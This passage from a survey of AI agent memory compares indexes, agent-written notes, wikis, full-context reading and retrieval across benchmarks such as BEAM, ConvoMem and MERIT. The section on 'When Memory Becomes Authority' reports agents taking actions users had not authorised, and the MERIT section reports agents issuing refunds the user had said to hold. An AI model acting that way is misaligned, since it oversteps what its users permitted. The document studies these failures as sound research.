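Each entry links to the chunks it came from. To save money, the job reads the user's messages in full but only the first 240 characters of each of the assistant's, which comes to about 15% of the text. A system that replaced the record with these entries would lose much of what the assistant said, but Mnemon can still find it by searching the record.

When a question arrives, a language model writes several search queries and lists up to three things the reply needs. Jev, a second model that specialises in fast yes-or-no judgments, checks whether the reply needs each chunk and whether a later message has made the chunk out of date. The answering model then reads the relevant index entries and up to 16 chunks, about 3,800 tokens in total.

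Wang measured what the index contributes by removing it and asking the same questions again. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions on all four benchmarks below. BEAM-100K and BEAM-10M are versions of BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to 10 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Score with the index | Gain from the index | Cost of building the index, per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 91.7 | 2.5 | $0.013 |
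| LongMemEval-S | 83.8 | 4.4 | $0.017 |
| BEAM-100K | 64.5 | 6.2 | $0.012 |
| BEAM-10M | 51.2 | 5.9 | $1.62 |

The gains came mostly on questions whose wording doesn't point to the evidence. These were multi-hop and temporal questions on LoCoMo, and knowledge updates and questions that span several sessions on LongMemEval-S. On BEAM, the index helped with following earlier instructions, tracking changed facts, summarising, and declining to answer when the history didn't contain the answer. If the argument for compression is right, these are the kinds of question it should help with.

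The LoCoMo gain is the least certain. Wang reports a 95% confidence interval above zero for each gain, but ran each configuration only once. Two identical runs of an earlier version differed by up to 2.6 points. Wang designed the index after seeing Mnemon's results on BEAM-100K and developed the system on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so none of these three benchmarks is an independent test. On a fifth benchmark, HaluMem, which tests for false memories, the index improved results under one LLM judge and worsened them under the other.

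Mnemon doesn't support the argument from cost. The index made each question 1.17 to 1.37 times as expensive to answer, mainly because Jev had to judge the index entries as well as the chunks. Building the index is an additional cost, and how much it adds per question depends on how many questions share a history. On LoCoMo, where about 150 questions share one, it is negligible. On LongMemEval-S, where each history has one question, it is about five times the cost of answering. On BEAM-10M, with 20 questions per history, it adds about 8 cents per question, compared with half a cent for answering.

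Two other comparisons in the paper test organising in advance more broadly, with conflicting results. Jev-Mem uses the same Jev model to label each turn and link it to earlier ones as it writes to memory. It scored 84.4% on LoCoMo, 7.3 points below Mnemon, and spent about nine times as much preparing each history. The two systems differ in other ways, as Wang acknowledges, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of doing the work early.

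On LongMemEval-S, however, Mnemon scored 83.8%, against 89.2% for MemOS, which organises conversations into memory units in advance. MemOS did much better on temporal questions (89.5% against 76.7%) and preference questions (100% against 76.7%). When Wang replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a stronger reasoning model and left the stored records and index unchanged, Mnemon reached 92.5% and 100% on these two types. As on MEME, a stronger model seems to require less processing in advance.

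Mnemon is good evidence for adding an index to the raw record. The original chunks were available in every run, so the results provide no evidence for replacing the record.

### What Claude writes down

*The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, describes Anthropic's experiments on longer tasks than answering questions about a chat. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 covers the experiments in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

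In one experiment, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it learned the correct one and could write notes for later. It then started the next question in a new session with only its notes. 박 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with notes and 0.655 without, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with notes and 0.644 without.

Sonnet 4.6, an older model, listed untested guesses about its mistakes in its notes. Most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule for answering future questions and explained how it knew the rule was correct. A tested rule like this is called a schema, and the model has to work it out because no earlier session states it. But it was easy to record the wrong things. When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, the models lost most of the benefit of having notes.

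The experiment compares having notes with having no memory. An agent that could search the transcripts of its earlier sessions might have worked out the same rules when it needed them, so the result shows that memory helps but doesn't show that notes are better than search.

Anthropic also had Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for each battle and each item it picked up, and had won one of the badges that mark progress. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, had ten files and four badges. It left out what the screen already showed, such as its position and money, and kept plans, routes and lessons about how the game works.

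Fable 5 is also a far better player, so the badges don't measure the value of its notes. Some of the lessons were uncertain. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Claude changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a general rule, on the weak evidence of one catch, to change the timing after three failures.

### Checking notes against the record

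A note that was wrong from the start can mislead an agent in every later session. In another *Pokémon* run, Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly put it on the eastern side. Claude concluded that it had already crossed. It fell down the same one-way ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the city beyond the mountain.

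Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and corrected it. Playing from the corrected notes, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single case, but it is a clear argument for keeping the raw record, because without the transcripts Claude would have had nothing to check the notes against.

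Dreaming can also move important notes into a file that the model reads at the start of every session. 机器之心 gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file and uses them as a guide to the rest. This solves the nut allergy problem, because the model reads the note even when nothing prompts it to search. The file has to stay short, since it takes up space in every session and Claude follows long instruction files less reliably. Any error in the file is also loaded into every session.

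Notes outside such a file still depend on retrieval. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test, but loaded only six memory entries before seeing each task. When a puzzle recurred and the right rule was in memory, the agent received that rule only 40 times out of 154.

### A wiki of 350,000 files

Anthropic's most direct comparison with search used about 350,000 internal files, or roughly 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had acquired. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files and built a wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects. They merged duplicate pages and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured how many of the marking criteria the answers met:

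| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki only, after 2 sessions of building | 13% |
| Wiki only, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search only | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

The wiki was most useful as an index. It did slightly worse than search when it replaced the files, even after 128 sessions. Adding it to search raised the score by eight points and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. But there were only 25 questions, so eight points is equivalent to the criteria for two of them, and a different set could easily have given a different gap.

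Reading every file once to build the wiki would use 420 million tokens, as many as the wiki saves over 21,000 questions. The agents may have read only part of the collection, but a wiki on this scale makes financial sense only if many people use it or if the better answers are worth paying for.

Anthropic repeated the comparison on legal tasks from LAB, a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. On a set of 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% when it consulted a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of the questions required information from several documents, and many called for judgment or arithmetic. In another task, a search could usually find each point in a single document, and the wiki did not clearly improve results. In a third, the wiki did not compress the source material. Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling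 203 kilobytes.

In a fourth task, consolidation lost information even though the agents had the right documents. Several agents summarised contract terms in one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal memo based on the resulting wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list, or 72%. Anthropic had Claude study the failures, revise its instructions for building the wiki and start again. This time one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The share of facts captured rose to 100%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. Claude had learned from its mistakes on the same task, so it might do less well on new contracts. The improvement also came partly from compressing the terms less.

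All of these tests used business documents, which are more orderly than conversations. In a contract, for example, the meaning is usually explicit and later passages rarely reverse earlier ones.

### Losing track of who said what

In conversation, the value of a statement often depends on who made it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) gives the example of a note that reads "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said so, or a third party may have reported it without the user's confirmation. If a system stores only the note, an agent can't tell which happened and might update the user's profile based on hearsay.

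To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues created 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside document or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven language models then turned the histories into notes, each using seven sets of instructions. Five of the sets were adapted from existing systems, including Mem0 and Letta, so the results describe these ways of writing notes and not the complete products.

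In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The exception avoided this error only because it recorded none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74% of the unconfirmed claims, gave too much authority to 17.8% and recorded 8.2% correctly. When they did record an unconfirmed claim, they therefore gave it too much authority about two times in three. The models also left out many facts they should have kept, recording claims the user stated directly only 61.5% of the time.

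Better instructions prevent much of the damage. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something to keep, the models gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. Telling them also to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%. In a separate test that ran from writing notes to acting on them, agents took actions the user hadn't authorised in 16.9% of cases. When the system identified the message behind each note and stored a label based on who had sent it, unauthorised actions fell to zero and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

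The labels worked because they restored a connection to the original message. A raw record keeps this connection by default, as does an index that links each fact to its source, but a store of bare facts has to be designed to preserve it.

### Whether strong models still benefit

Kumar's report for Hatchery is the most direct challenge to the case for distilling. It found that consolidation added nothing over the logs when the model was strong. Mnemon's results don't fit that finding well. With a reasoning model answering, the gain from the index fell only from 2.5 to 1.9 points on LoCoMo and from 4.4 to 4.0 on LongMemEval-S.

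The difference may come from how much each agent can read. Mnemon's answering model receives a selection of under 4,000 tokens, so a ready-made timeline saves it from reconstructing events from a few chunks. Hatchery's agent can keep querying its log and assemble the timeline itself. But Claude also had a search tool in the Stainless test, and Opus 5 still did better with the wiki.

The size of the history doesn't explain the difference either, at least in Mnemon's case, since its index helped about as much at 100,000 tokens as at 10 million. The kind of question seems to matter more. In the legal tasks, Claude gained 14 points from a wiki when most answers drew on several documents, but showed no clear gain when one document was usually enough.

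## Whether a long context window makes memory systems unnecessary

Search and compression both select what a model reads. If the model can read the whole history, nothing needs to be selected, so no information is lost because a search missed a passage or a note left out a detail. On this view, memory systems only make up for small context windows, and larger windows will make them unnecessary.

The results so far are mixed. On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far better with the full history than with RAW-RAG's search results. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o did much worse with the full history than with the evidence sessions alone, so a model can fail to use an answer that is in its context.

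Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, base their case for full context on how histories grow. A conversation history starts empty, unlike the document collections that companies search, which are huge from the start. They estimate that someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, a tenth of a million-token window.

### ConvoMem

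Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce built a benchmark of 75,336 questions, about 150 times as many as LongMemEval. The questions cover facts the user stated, things the assistant said, facts that changed, preferences, questions the history can't answer, and implicit connections. In one example of an implicit connection, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks how to relax at the weekend. A good answer avoids anything that requires walking, though the question doesn't mention the ankle.

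About half of the questions need evidence from more than one message, and some need six. For instance, to calculate how many Nvidia shares a user owns, a system has to find two purchases and a sale (50 + 30 − 20 = 60). Language models wrote the conversations, which are 80 to 120 messages long, and small models checked the questions. A question was kept only if the models could answer it from the evidence conversations but failed when any one of them was missing. Fewer than 5% of the candidate questions passed. Each test history contains between 2 and 300 conversations.

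Pakhomov and colleagues summarise their results for histories of under 150 conversations as 70–82% for full context, even on the hardest questions with evidence in several messages, against 30–45% for Mem0. These two ranges don't seem to describe the same questions. In the detailed results, 30–45% is Mem0's range on preference questions, nearly all of which have a single evidence message. Full context scored 77–90% on them. Mem0 did much better on facts the user had stated:

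| Questions | Full context | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| User facts, shortest histories | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| User facts in one message, 300 conversations | 84% | 61% |
| User facts across three messages, 300 conversations | 75% | 38% |
| User facts across six messages, 300 conversations | 83% | 25% |
| Preferences, all lengths | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Implicit connections, all lengths | 63–82% | 25–45% |

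Full context does best in every row, but the results are evidence against only one form of compression. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test a plain search of the raw record, although they write in their subtitle that the first 150 conversations "don't need RAG".

The memory method most competitive with reading the whole history at once divides the history into blocks of ten conversations. A model extracts whatever is relevant from each block, and a second step answers from the extracts. On questions about implicit connections with one evidence message, at 300 conversations, this method scored 70.8%, against 63.5% for reading everything at once. With two evidence messages, it scored 57.7%, against 65.5%. Splitting the history seems to help a model notice a single relevant remark but to make it harder to connect two.

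Pakhomov and colleagues suggest using full context for roughly the first 30 conversations. It still works up to 150 but becomes expensive. Between 150 and 300 they favour extraction in blocks, and beyond 300 they expect most developers to need a system like Mem0. These thresholds reflect cost and response time more than accuracy. At 300 conversations, full context cost up to 9 cents per question and took 23 seconds, whereas Mem0 cost about a tenth of a cent and took 3 to 7 seconds, but full context was still at least 23 points more accurate on user facts. If processing long contexts becomes cheaper and faster, the thresholds should rise.

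Accuracy also fell as the history grew, even though full context discards nothing. On user facts, it dropped from about 95% to between 75% and 83%. At 300 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly higher on implicit connections than the cheaper Flash (65.8% versus 63.5%), while the smallest model, Flash Lite, scored 39.8%.

### What rereading costs

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, calculated when extracting facts from a history becomes cheaper than rereading it. In their version of Mem0, GPT-5-nano extracts the facts and GPT-5-mini answers each question using the 20 facts closest to it. They compared this with giving the whole history to GPT-5-mini or to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

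| Benchmark | Mem0 | Full context, GPT-5-mini | Full context, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| LongMemEval-S | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

Given the full conversation history, GPT-OSS-120B beat Mem0 easily on LoCoMo's short conversations but not on LongMemEval-S, where the histories are about six times as long. Using full context in place of a memory system therefore requires a model that can make good use of a long text as well as fit it in its context window.

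Mem0's errors often came from missing details. One LongMemEval question asks how many days passed between a visit to the Museum of Modern Art and an exhibition at the Met. The retrieved memory included only the user's interest in art-themed day trips, so the model answered 0 instead of 7. A search of the original messages could have found both dates. With GPT-4.1-mini, RAW-RAG scored about 5 points higher on LongMemEval-S than GPT-5-mini did with the full history. The models and judges differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but full context probably doesn't have as large a lead over a good search system as it has over Mem0.

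Mem0 cost more than reading the full history at first, but less after enough questions. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, Mem0's extraction cost a one-time 4.4 cents, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. GPT-5-mini cost 2.65 cents to read the whole history for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one. Later questions cost less because of prompt caching, a discount that providers give when a request begins with text the model has recently processed. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assumed a 90% discount. Mem0 became cheaper at the tenth question and was 26% cheaper by the twentieth. The break-even point was 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and 9 for one of 500,000.

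This result depends heavily on caching. Without the discount, Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a 95% discount for OpenAI's leading model in November 2026. At that rate, with the study's other prices unchanged, the break-even point would be about 20 questions. But OpenAI keeps the processed text for only 30 minutes or, for a higher fee, 12 hours, so someone who asks one question a day would pay the full price each time.

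Rereading a history costs the most when it nearly fills the context window. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI doubles the price for requests above 272,000 tokens. One question about a 900,000-token history would cost $14.40 for the input alone, or 72 cents if the history were cached.

These costs are a reason to give the model only part of the history, but not to choose that part before a question is asked. At the indexing price in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study, a searchable index of a 100,000-token raw record would cost about 0.2 cents. Giving GPT-5-mini 5,000 tokens of search results would add about 0.13 cents per question. Even for the first question, when the cost of indexing is included, the total is far below the cost of reading the whole history or distilling it.

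### The ratio of history to window

Whether a model can read the whole history depends on this ratio:

ρ = L / C

where L is the length of the history and C is the context window, both in tokens. If ρ is 1 or less, the history fits. If ρ is more than 1, the model can read at most 1/ρ of the history at once, so a ratio of 10 leaves at least 90% unread.

Leading models in late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. TrustList gives 1,050,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a limit of 922,000 on input. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives one million for Anthropic's model. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the input shares that space with the model's reasoning and answer. The table uses a round million and adds a 128,000-token window for comparison.

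| Benchmark | History length (tokens) | ρ, million-token window | ρ, 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 17,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| LongMemEval-S | about 115,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| LongMemEval-M | about 1.5 million | 1.5 | 12 |
| BEAM, shortest | about 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| BEAM | 500,000 | 0.5 | 4 |
| BEAM | 1 million | 1 | 8 |
| BEAM, longest | 10 million | 10 | 78 |

A LoCoMo conversation fills about 2% of a current window. LongMemEval-S nearly filled the smaller window but takes up only about a ninth of the larger one. LongMemEval-M is near the larger window's limit, and *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) lists its length as one million tokens instead of 1.5 million. Only the longest version of BEAM, the benchmark introduced in that paper, is far too long for current models.

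Users may get a smaller context window than the model supports. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reports subscribers' complaints that Gemini chats lost earlier messages well before reaching the advertised million tokens.

### How BEAM's conversations are made

BEAM appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 100 conversations, each between one user and an assistant, in the four lengths shown above. The conversations cover 19 subject areas, including coding, mathematics, health, investment and travel.

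Each conversation begins as a plan. GPT-4.1 proposes a title and theme, which people then edit. The user has an invented name, age, job and personality, and a circle of family and friends. Llama 3.3 70B writes 15 to 20 storylines that develop over time, such as career progress, and arranges them into stages, each with a list of dated events. Because these plans contained too few contradictions, changed facts and standing instructions, GPT-4.1 adds some to every stage.

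One plan can't fill 10 million tokens, so each of the longest conversations uses ten linked plans. The plans may cover successive events, such as a trip and then a job search, or they may divide up one story. For a journey abroad, three plans might cover the preparations, five the journey and two the user's reflections afterwards. The model writes each plan using the previous plan, a summary of earlier ones and the themes of later ones, so it can have the user reserve tickets for a trip that comes much later.

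Llama turns the events into user messages, a few events at a time. One copy of a model then plays the assistant and another plays the user. The user answers the assistant's questions and sometimes asks a follow-up question. The longest conversations average more than 10,000 messages from each side.

GPT-4.1-mini selects events from the plan and drafts test questions about them, with answers and pointers to the relevant messages. People then discard or correct faulty questions and keep two per conversation for each of ten abilities, 2,000 in total.

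| Ability | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Information extraction | Recall a name, number or other detail |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Combine evidence from separate parts of the conversation |
| Knowledge update | Use the latest version of a changed fact |
| Temporal reasoning | Work out dates, durations and other relations in time |
| Abstention | Decline when the conversation has no answer |
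| Preference following | Fit a response to the user's changing preferences |
| Instruction following | Keep to a constraint the user set much earlier |
| Event ordering | Put developments in the order they came up |
| Contradiction resolution | Notice that two distant statements conflict |
| Summarisation | Condense what the conversation said about a subject |

Annotators break each reference answer into separate points, and an LLM judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Event ordering is scored with Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two orderings agree.

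### How BEAM scores change with length

Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models that are now well behind the best: Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano. Each model answered from the full conversation, from five exchanges found by naive retrieval, and with LIGHT, a memory system that Tavakoli and colleagues designed. LIGHT searches the original exchanges and adds the latest messages. It also keeps a scratchpad of notes, which it compresses to 15,000 tokens whenever they exceed 30,000. These are the average scores across the four models:

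| Conversation length | Full context | Naive retrieval | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 500,000 | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 1 million | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| 10 million | 12% | 22% | 23% |

At 10 million tokens, "full context" means the most recent part of the conversation that fits in the window, so the model that scored 12% was not given most of the evidence. Qwen2.5's 128,000-token window was also too small for the 500,000- and million-token conversations. GPT-4.1-nano has a million-token window, but its score still fell from 24% at the shortest length to 19% at both middle lengths, so some of the decline came from difficulty using long text.

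Naive retrieval's lead over full context at 100,000 tokens is less impressive than it appears. With Llama 4 Maverick, 6 of the 8.3 points came from abstention, which means declining to answer unanswerable questions. The model correctly declined 80% of such questions when it saw five exchanges and 20% when it saw the whole conversation. A model with little to read is less likely to mistake something for an answer, but it will also decline when the search has failed to find an answer that exists. On information extraction, where the conversation contains the answer, full context led by 12 points.

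The 10-million-token results also rest on few questions. The increments between published scores imply only ten conversations at that length, and so 20 questions per ability. Mnemon, with a newer model, later scored more than twice as high on these questions, so the low scores in the table don't show the limit of what search can do.

### Reducing the read budget

Lengthening the history is one way to raise ρ. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced how much the model could read and kept the tasks the same. The tasks were sequences of actions with software tools, such as managing files, controlling a vehicle, trading shares and booking travel. Later steps depended on details from earlier ones, although the tasks were not conversations about a person's life. When the text exceeded the budget, the system cut off the oldest history and kept the current request and the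 memory.

Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with no memory method and with each of 15 methods. They report the gain from the best method at each budget. The last column gives the average gain across all 15, calculated from their scores:

| Budget (tokens) | No memory method | Best method | Gain, best method | Gain, average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28.5% | 43.0% | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| 32,000 | 35.5% | 49.5% | 14.0 | 3.1 |
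| 64,000 | 45.3% | 53.1% | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 128,000 | 39.5% | 48.0% | 8.5 | 0.7 |

The best of 15 methods will usually look good, partly by luck, so the average gain is a better guide to what a typical method adds. The average gain shrinks to almost nothing at 128,000 tokens, where six of the 15 methods scored below the model with no memory. This supports the view that a larger window reduces the need for memory. The 64,000-token results need some caution because the vehicle-control scores are unusually high and most are not multiples of 2%, as they should be with 50 tasks of each type.

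Some of the benefit remains because strategies drawn from experience can help a model even when it can read every earlier step. ReasoningBank, which stores such strategies, was the best method at three of the four budgets. BM25, a keyword search, gained 8 points at 16,000 tokens but only 1 at 128,000, since finding the original text again adds little once it fits in the context window. Compression did not always help either. MemAgent and MemoBrain, which condense the recent history, scored below the model with no memory at the smallest budget, where condensing could have helped most.

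The value of memory also depended on the model. In a separate test that included LongMemEval questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 32.3% of them correctly from the full history, 50.3% with BM25 and 52.0% with Mem0. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.0% from the full history. Switching to Gemini raised the score more than adding either memory method to DeepSeek, but Wang and colleagues didn't test Gemini with a memory method, which might have raised its score too.

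### Length and the choice between search and compression

When a history is several times longer than the context window, a system cannot do well on a test by reading it all at once. The system can still search the history or compress it. A search index can return five exchanges from 10 million tokens, just as it can from 100,000.

BEAM's scores for two abilities, again averaged over the four models, show how differently length affects different questions:

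| Method | Information extraction, 100,000 | Information extraction, 10 million | Summarisation, 100,000 | Summarisation, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 39% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Naive retrieval | 36% | 33% | 9% | 7% |
| LIGHT | 50% | 29% | 20% | 20% |

On information extraction, naive retrieval's score fell only about 3 points when conversations were a hundred times longer, while LIGHT's fell 21 points and dropped below it. LIGHT's scratchpad probably contributed to this, because 15,000 to 30,000 tokens of notes can cover much of a short conversation but are at most 0.3% of the longest one. On summarisation, where five exchanges rarely cover the subject, LIGHT scored higher at both lengths. The comparison between lengths is rough because each has its own conversations and questions. Even so, which method did better depended on the type of question, and greater length did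 not consistently favour compression.

Tavakoli and colleagues also removed parts of LIGHT to see what each contributed. At 100,000 tokens, removing search made no difference and removing the scratchpad lowered performance by 1.1%. At 10 million tokens, removing search lowered it by 8.5% and removing the scratchpad by 3.7%. Both parts helped more in the longer conversations, especially search. But LIGHT finds the original exchanges through extracted facts and summaries, so its search also benefits from work done in advance.

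A longer history can make search harder when the added text resembles the evidence, and the number of competing passages can matter more than the number of tokens. Suppose Priya's history gains 400 sessions about recipes and tax. A search for how she travels to work will still find the same few messages. If it instead gains 40 sessions in which she compares bus routes, considers moving house and describes her colleagues' journeys, the search will return many more plausible results, even though less text was added.

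### Padded and coherent histories

The easiest way to build a long history is to surround the evidence with unrelated sessions, as LongMemEval does. *DIALONG* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, 2026) proposes a similar method for its benchmark of short dialogues, which average 3,700 tokens. Joining enough separate dialogues to make 100 sessions would produce about 100,000 tokens. The paper notes that a question about the thirteenth session would still have one clear answer. This makes marking reliable, but it also means that no other session is a plausible alternative to the right one.

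Tavakoli and colleagues object to joining short sessions from different users because the abrupt changes of subject make the parts easy to tell apart. Pakhomov and colleagues are concerned that a system might recognise the evidence in LongMemEval by its style, because some of the unrelated sessions come from other collections. ConvoMem avoids this by generating evidence and filler in the same way. Neither group tested how much these shortcuts raise scores.

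A coherent history follows one person's life or project, so later sessions return to the same people, plans and problems. Someone planning a wedding may discuss the guest list 20 times, and a search for its final size will find many outdated numbers. Compression could help by tracking the list as it changes, but a mistaken update would also be more likely. Padding creates few such cases because the added text doesn't continue the person's story.

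Two annotators gave BEAM's conversations an average of 4.53 out of 5 for coherence and flow. They couldn't read the conversations in full, so they read 25 turns at the beginning, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus a few at random in between. The longest conversations average 7,757 turns, so the fixed samples cover about 1% of each. The ratings show that nearby messages fit together, but not that a detail from the first plan still holds in the tenth.

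On BEAM, naive retrieval's average score barely changed between 100,000 and one million tokens, then fell by about 7 points at 10 million. If coherent text makes search much harder as it accumulates, the score should have declined steadily. The added events may not have competed closely with the evidence until the conversations were very long, or the ten longest conversations may have had harder questions. To separate these explanations, a benchmark would need to place the same questions and evidence in two histories of equal length, one padded with unrelated sessions and the other filled with related events from the same person's life.

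## The case for testing actions instead of recall

Most benchmarks so far grade answers to questions. Some researchers think this is the wrong measure, because an agent's memory matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose Priya asks her agent to remind her when to leave for a meeting at the office. The agent might correctly say, when asked, that she now cycles to work, but still set the reminder using the driving time, which would make her late. A recall test would give the agent full marks despite this error.

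*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, for example, an agent buys a 75-inch television in one session and has to choose a stand that fits it in a later session. Agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo completed few of the tasks.

But low scores on hard tasks don't prove that memory is the problem. Some of the tasks, for example, are derivations from research papers in mathematics and physics. For the web search tasks, He and colleagues started from 830 existing questions and dropped those an agent could answer in a single interaction. This removes questions that need no memory but keeps those the agent failed for other reasons, such as searching the web badly.

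### How MERIT works

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark with much simpler tasks. An agent works through groups of four to six episodes, each a session with a simulated user and a set of software tools. The tasks involve customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one episode, the user and the agent might agree on a partial refund, but the user tells the agent not to issue it yet. The amount may change in a later episode. In the test episode, the agent has to issue the refund without being told the amount again. A program then checks the database to see whether the agent issued it correctly.

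The easiest tests need one fact. Harder ones need several facts at once, or the latest version of a fact that has changed.

MERIT automatically checks that the required value is missing from both the test episode's inputs and the starting database. Each value is also unique within its group of episodes, so the agent can't pick it up from another task. In early runs, some agents issued refunds as soon as they heard about them, so the database was already correct when the test began. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the database becomes correct during the test episode. A recall benchmark doesn't need this rule, because answering one question doesn't change the facts behind the next.

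The safeguards worked in the pilot. Agents without memory scored 0% on the tests that depended on earlier episodes, in all three subject areas and at all three levels of difficulty. The same agents completed 83–100% of similar tasks that didn't depend on earlier episodes, so they could generally use the tools.

Mishra and Mishra compared five ways of giving an agent memory:

- full replay, a full-context baseline with the transcripts in order
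- embedding retrieval, which is naive retrieval by similarity of meaning
- a summary that a language model rewrites after each episode
- a fact store, in which a language model extracts facts and overwrites old values
- a hybrid of the fact store and embedding retrieval

The study covers 23,440 episodes and cost $42.57 in model fees. The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini, and the main experiment added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

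### When facts change

On tests that needed one fact, every kind of memory raised the pilot model's success from 0% to between 55% and 100%. Which kind worked best depended on the test:

| Test requires | Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Embedding retrieval | 90% | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| One fact | Fact store | 100% | 55% | 80% | 78% |
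| Several facts | Embedding retrieval | 30% | 95% | 100% | 75% |
| Several facts | Fact store | 80% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Latest version of a fact | Embedding retrieval | 70% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Latest version of a fact | Fact store | 95% | 75% | 100% | 90% |

Retrieval did better on average when the facts stayed the same, and much worse when they changed. The fact store did poorly in IT operations because its language model failed to extract some of the details. An earlier version with hand-written extraction patterns scored 100% on the IT tests that needed several facts, compared with 40% here. Each score in the table seems to come from 20 tests, so a ten-point gap is a difference of two tests.

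The main experiment repeated the comparison with all three models. These are the ranges across the three subject areas for tests that required the latest version of a fact:

| Memory | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 37–70% | 45–70% | 30–95% |
| Rewritten summary | 80–100% | 90–100% | 100% |
| Fact store | 90–93% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Full replay | 100% | 100% | 100% |

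Retrieval was unpredictable as well as weaker. With retrieval, GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three customer support runs with different random seeds. In a smaller check, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, also did worse with retrieval, scoring 75%, compared with 100% with either the summary or the fact store.

These results favour compression over this form of search, but they don't show that raw text was the problem, since full replay also uses raw text and scored 100%. Retrieval returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. Replay puts them in order, while the summary and the fact store replace the old value. Adding dates to the search results, or sorting them by date, might close much of the gap, but Mishra and Mishra didn't test this.

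The histories were also very short. With full replay, an agent used an average of 2,914 tokens per episode on the easiest customer support tasks. As with LoCoMo, the agent could easily read the whole history, and a summary could keep almost all of it.

### Finding a fact without using it

In the pilot's tests of changed facts, embedding retrieval returned the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them (55%). The success rates imply 60 tests in total, so retrieval missed the latest value in about five. A benchmark that measured only whether retrieval found the evidence would have given it a score of about 92%, although the agent passed half the tests.

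The true share may be slightly higher than 55%. Mishra and Mishra counted a fact as used if its exact value appeared in the agent's tool calls. When a person checked 100 cases, the count was wrong in seven, usually because the agent had used the value in a different format.

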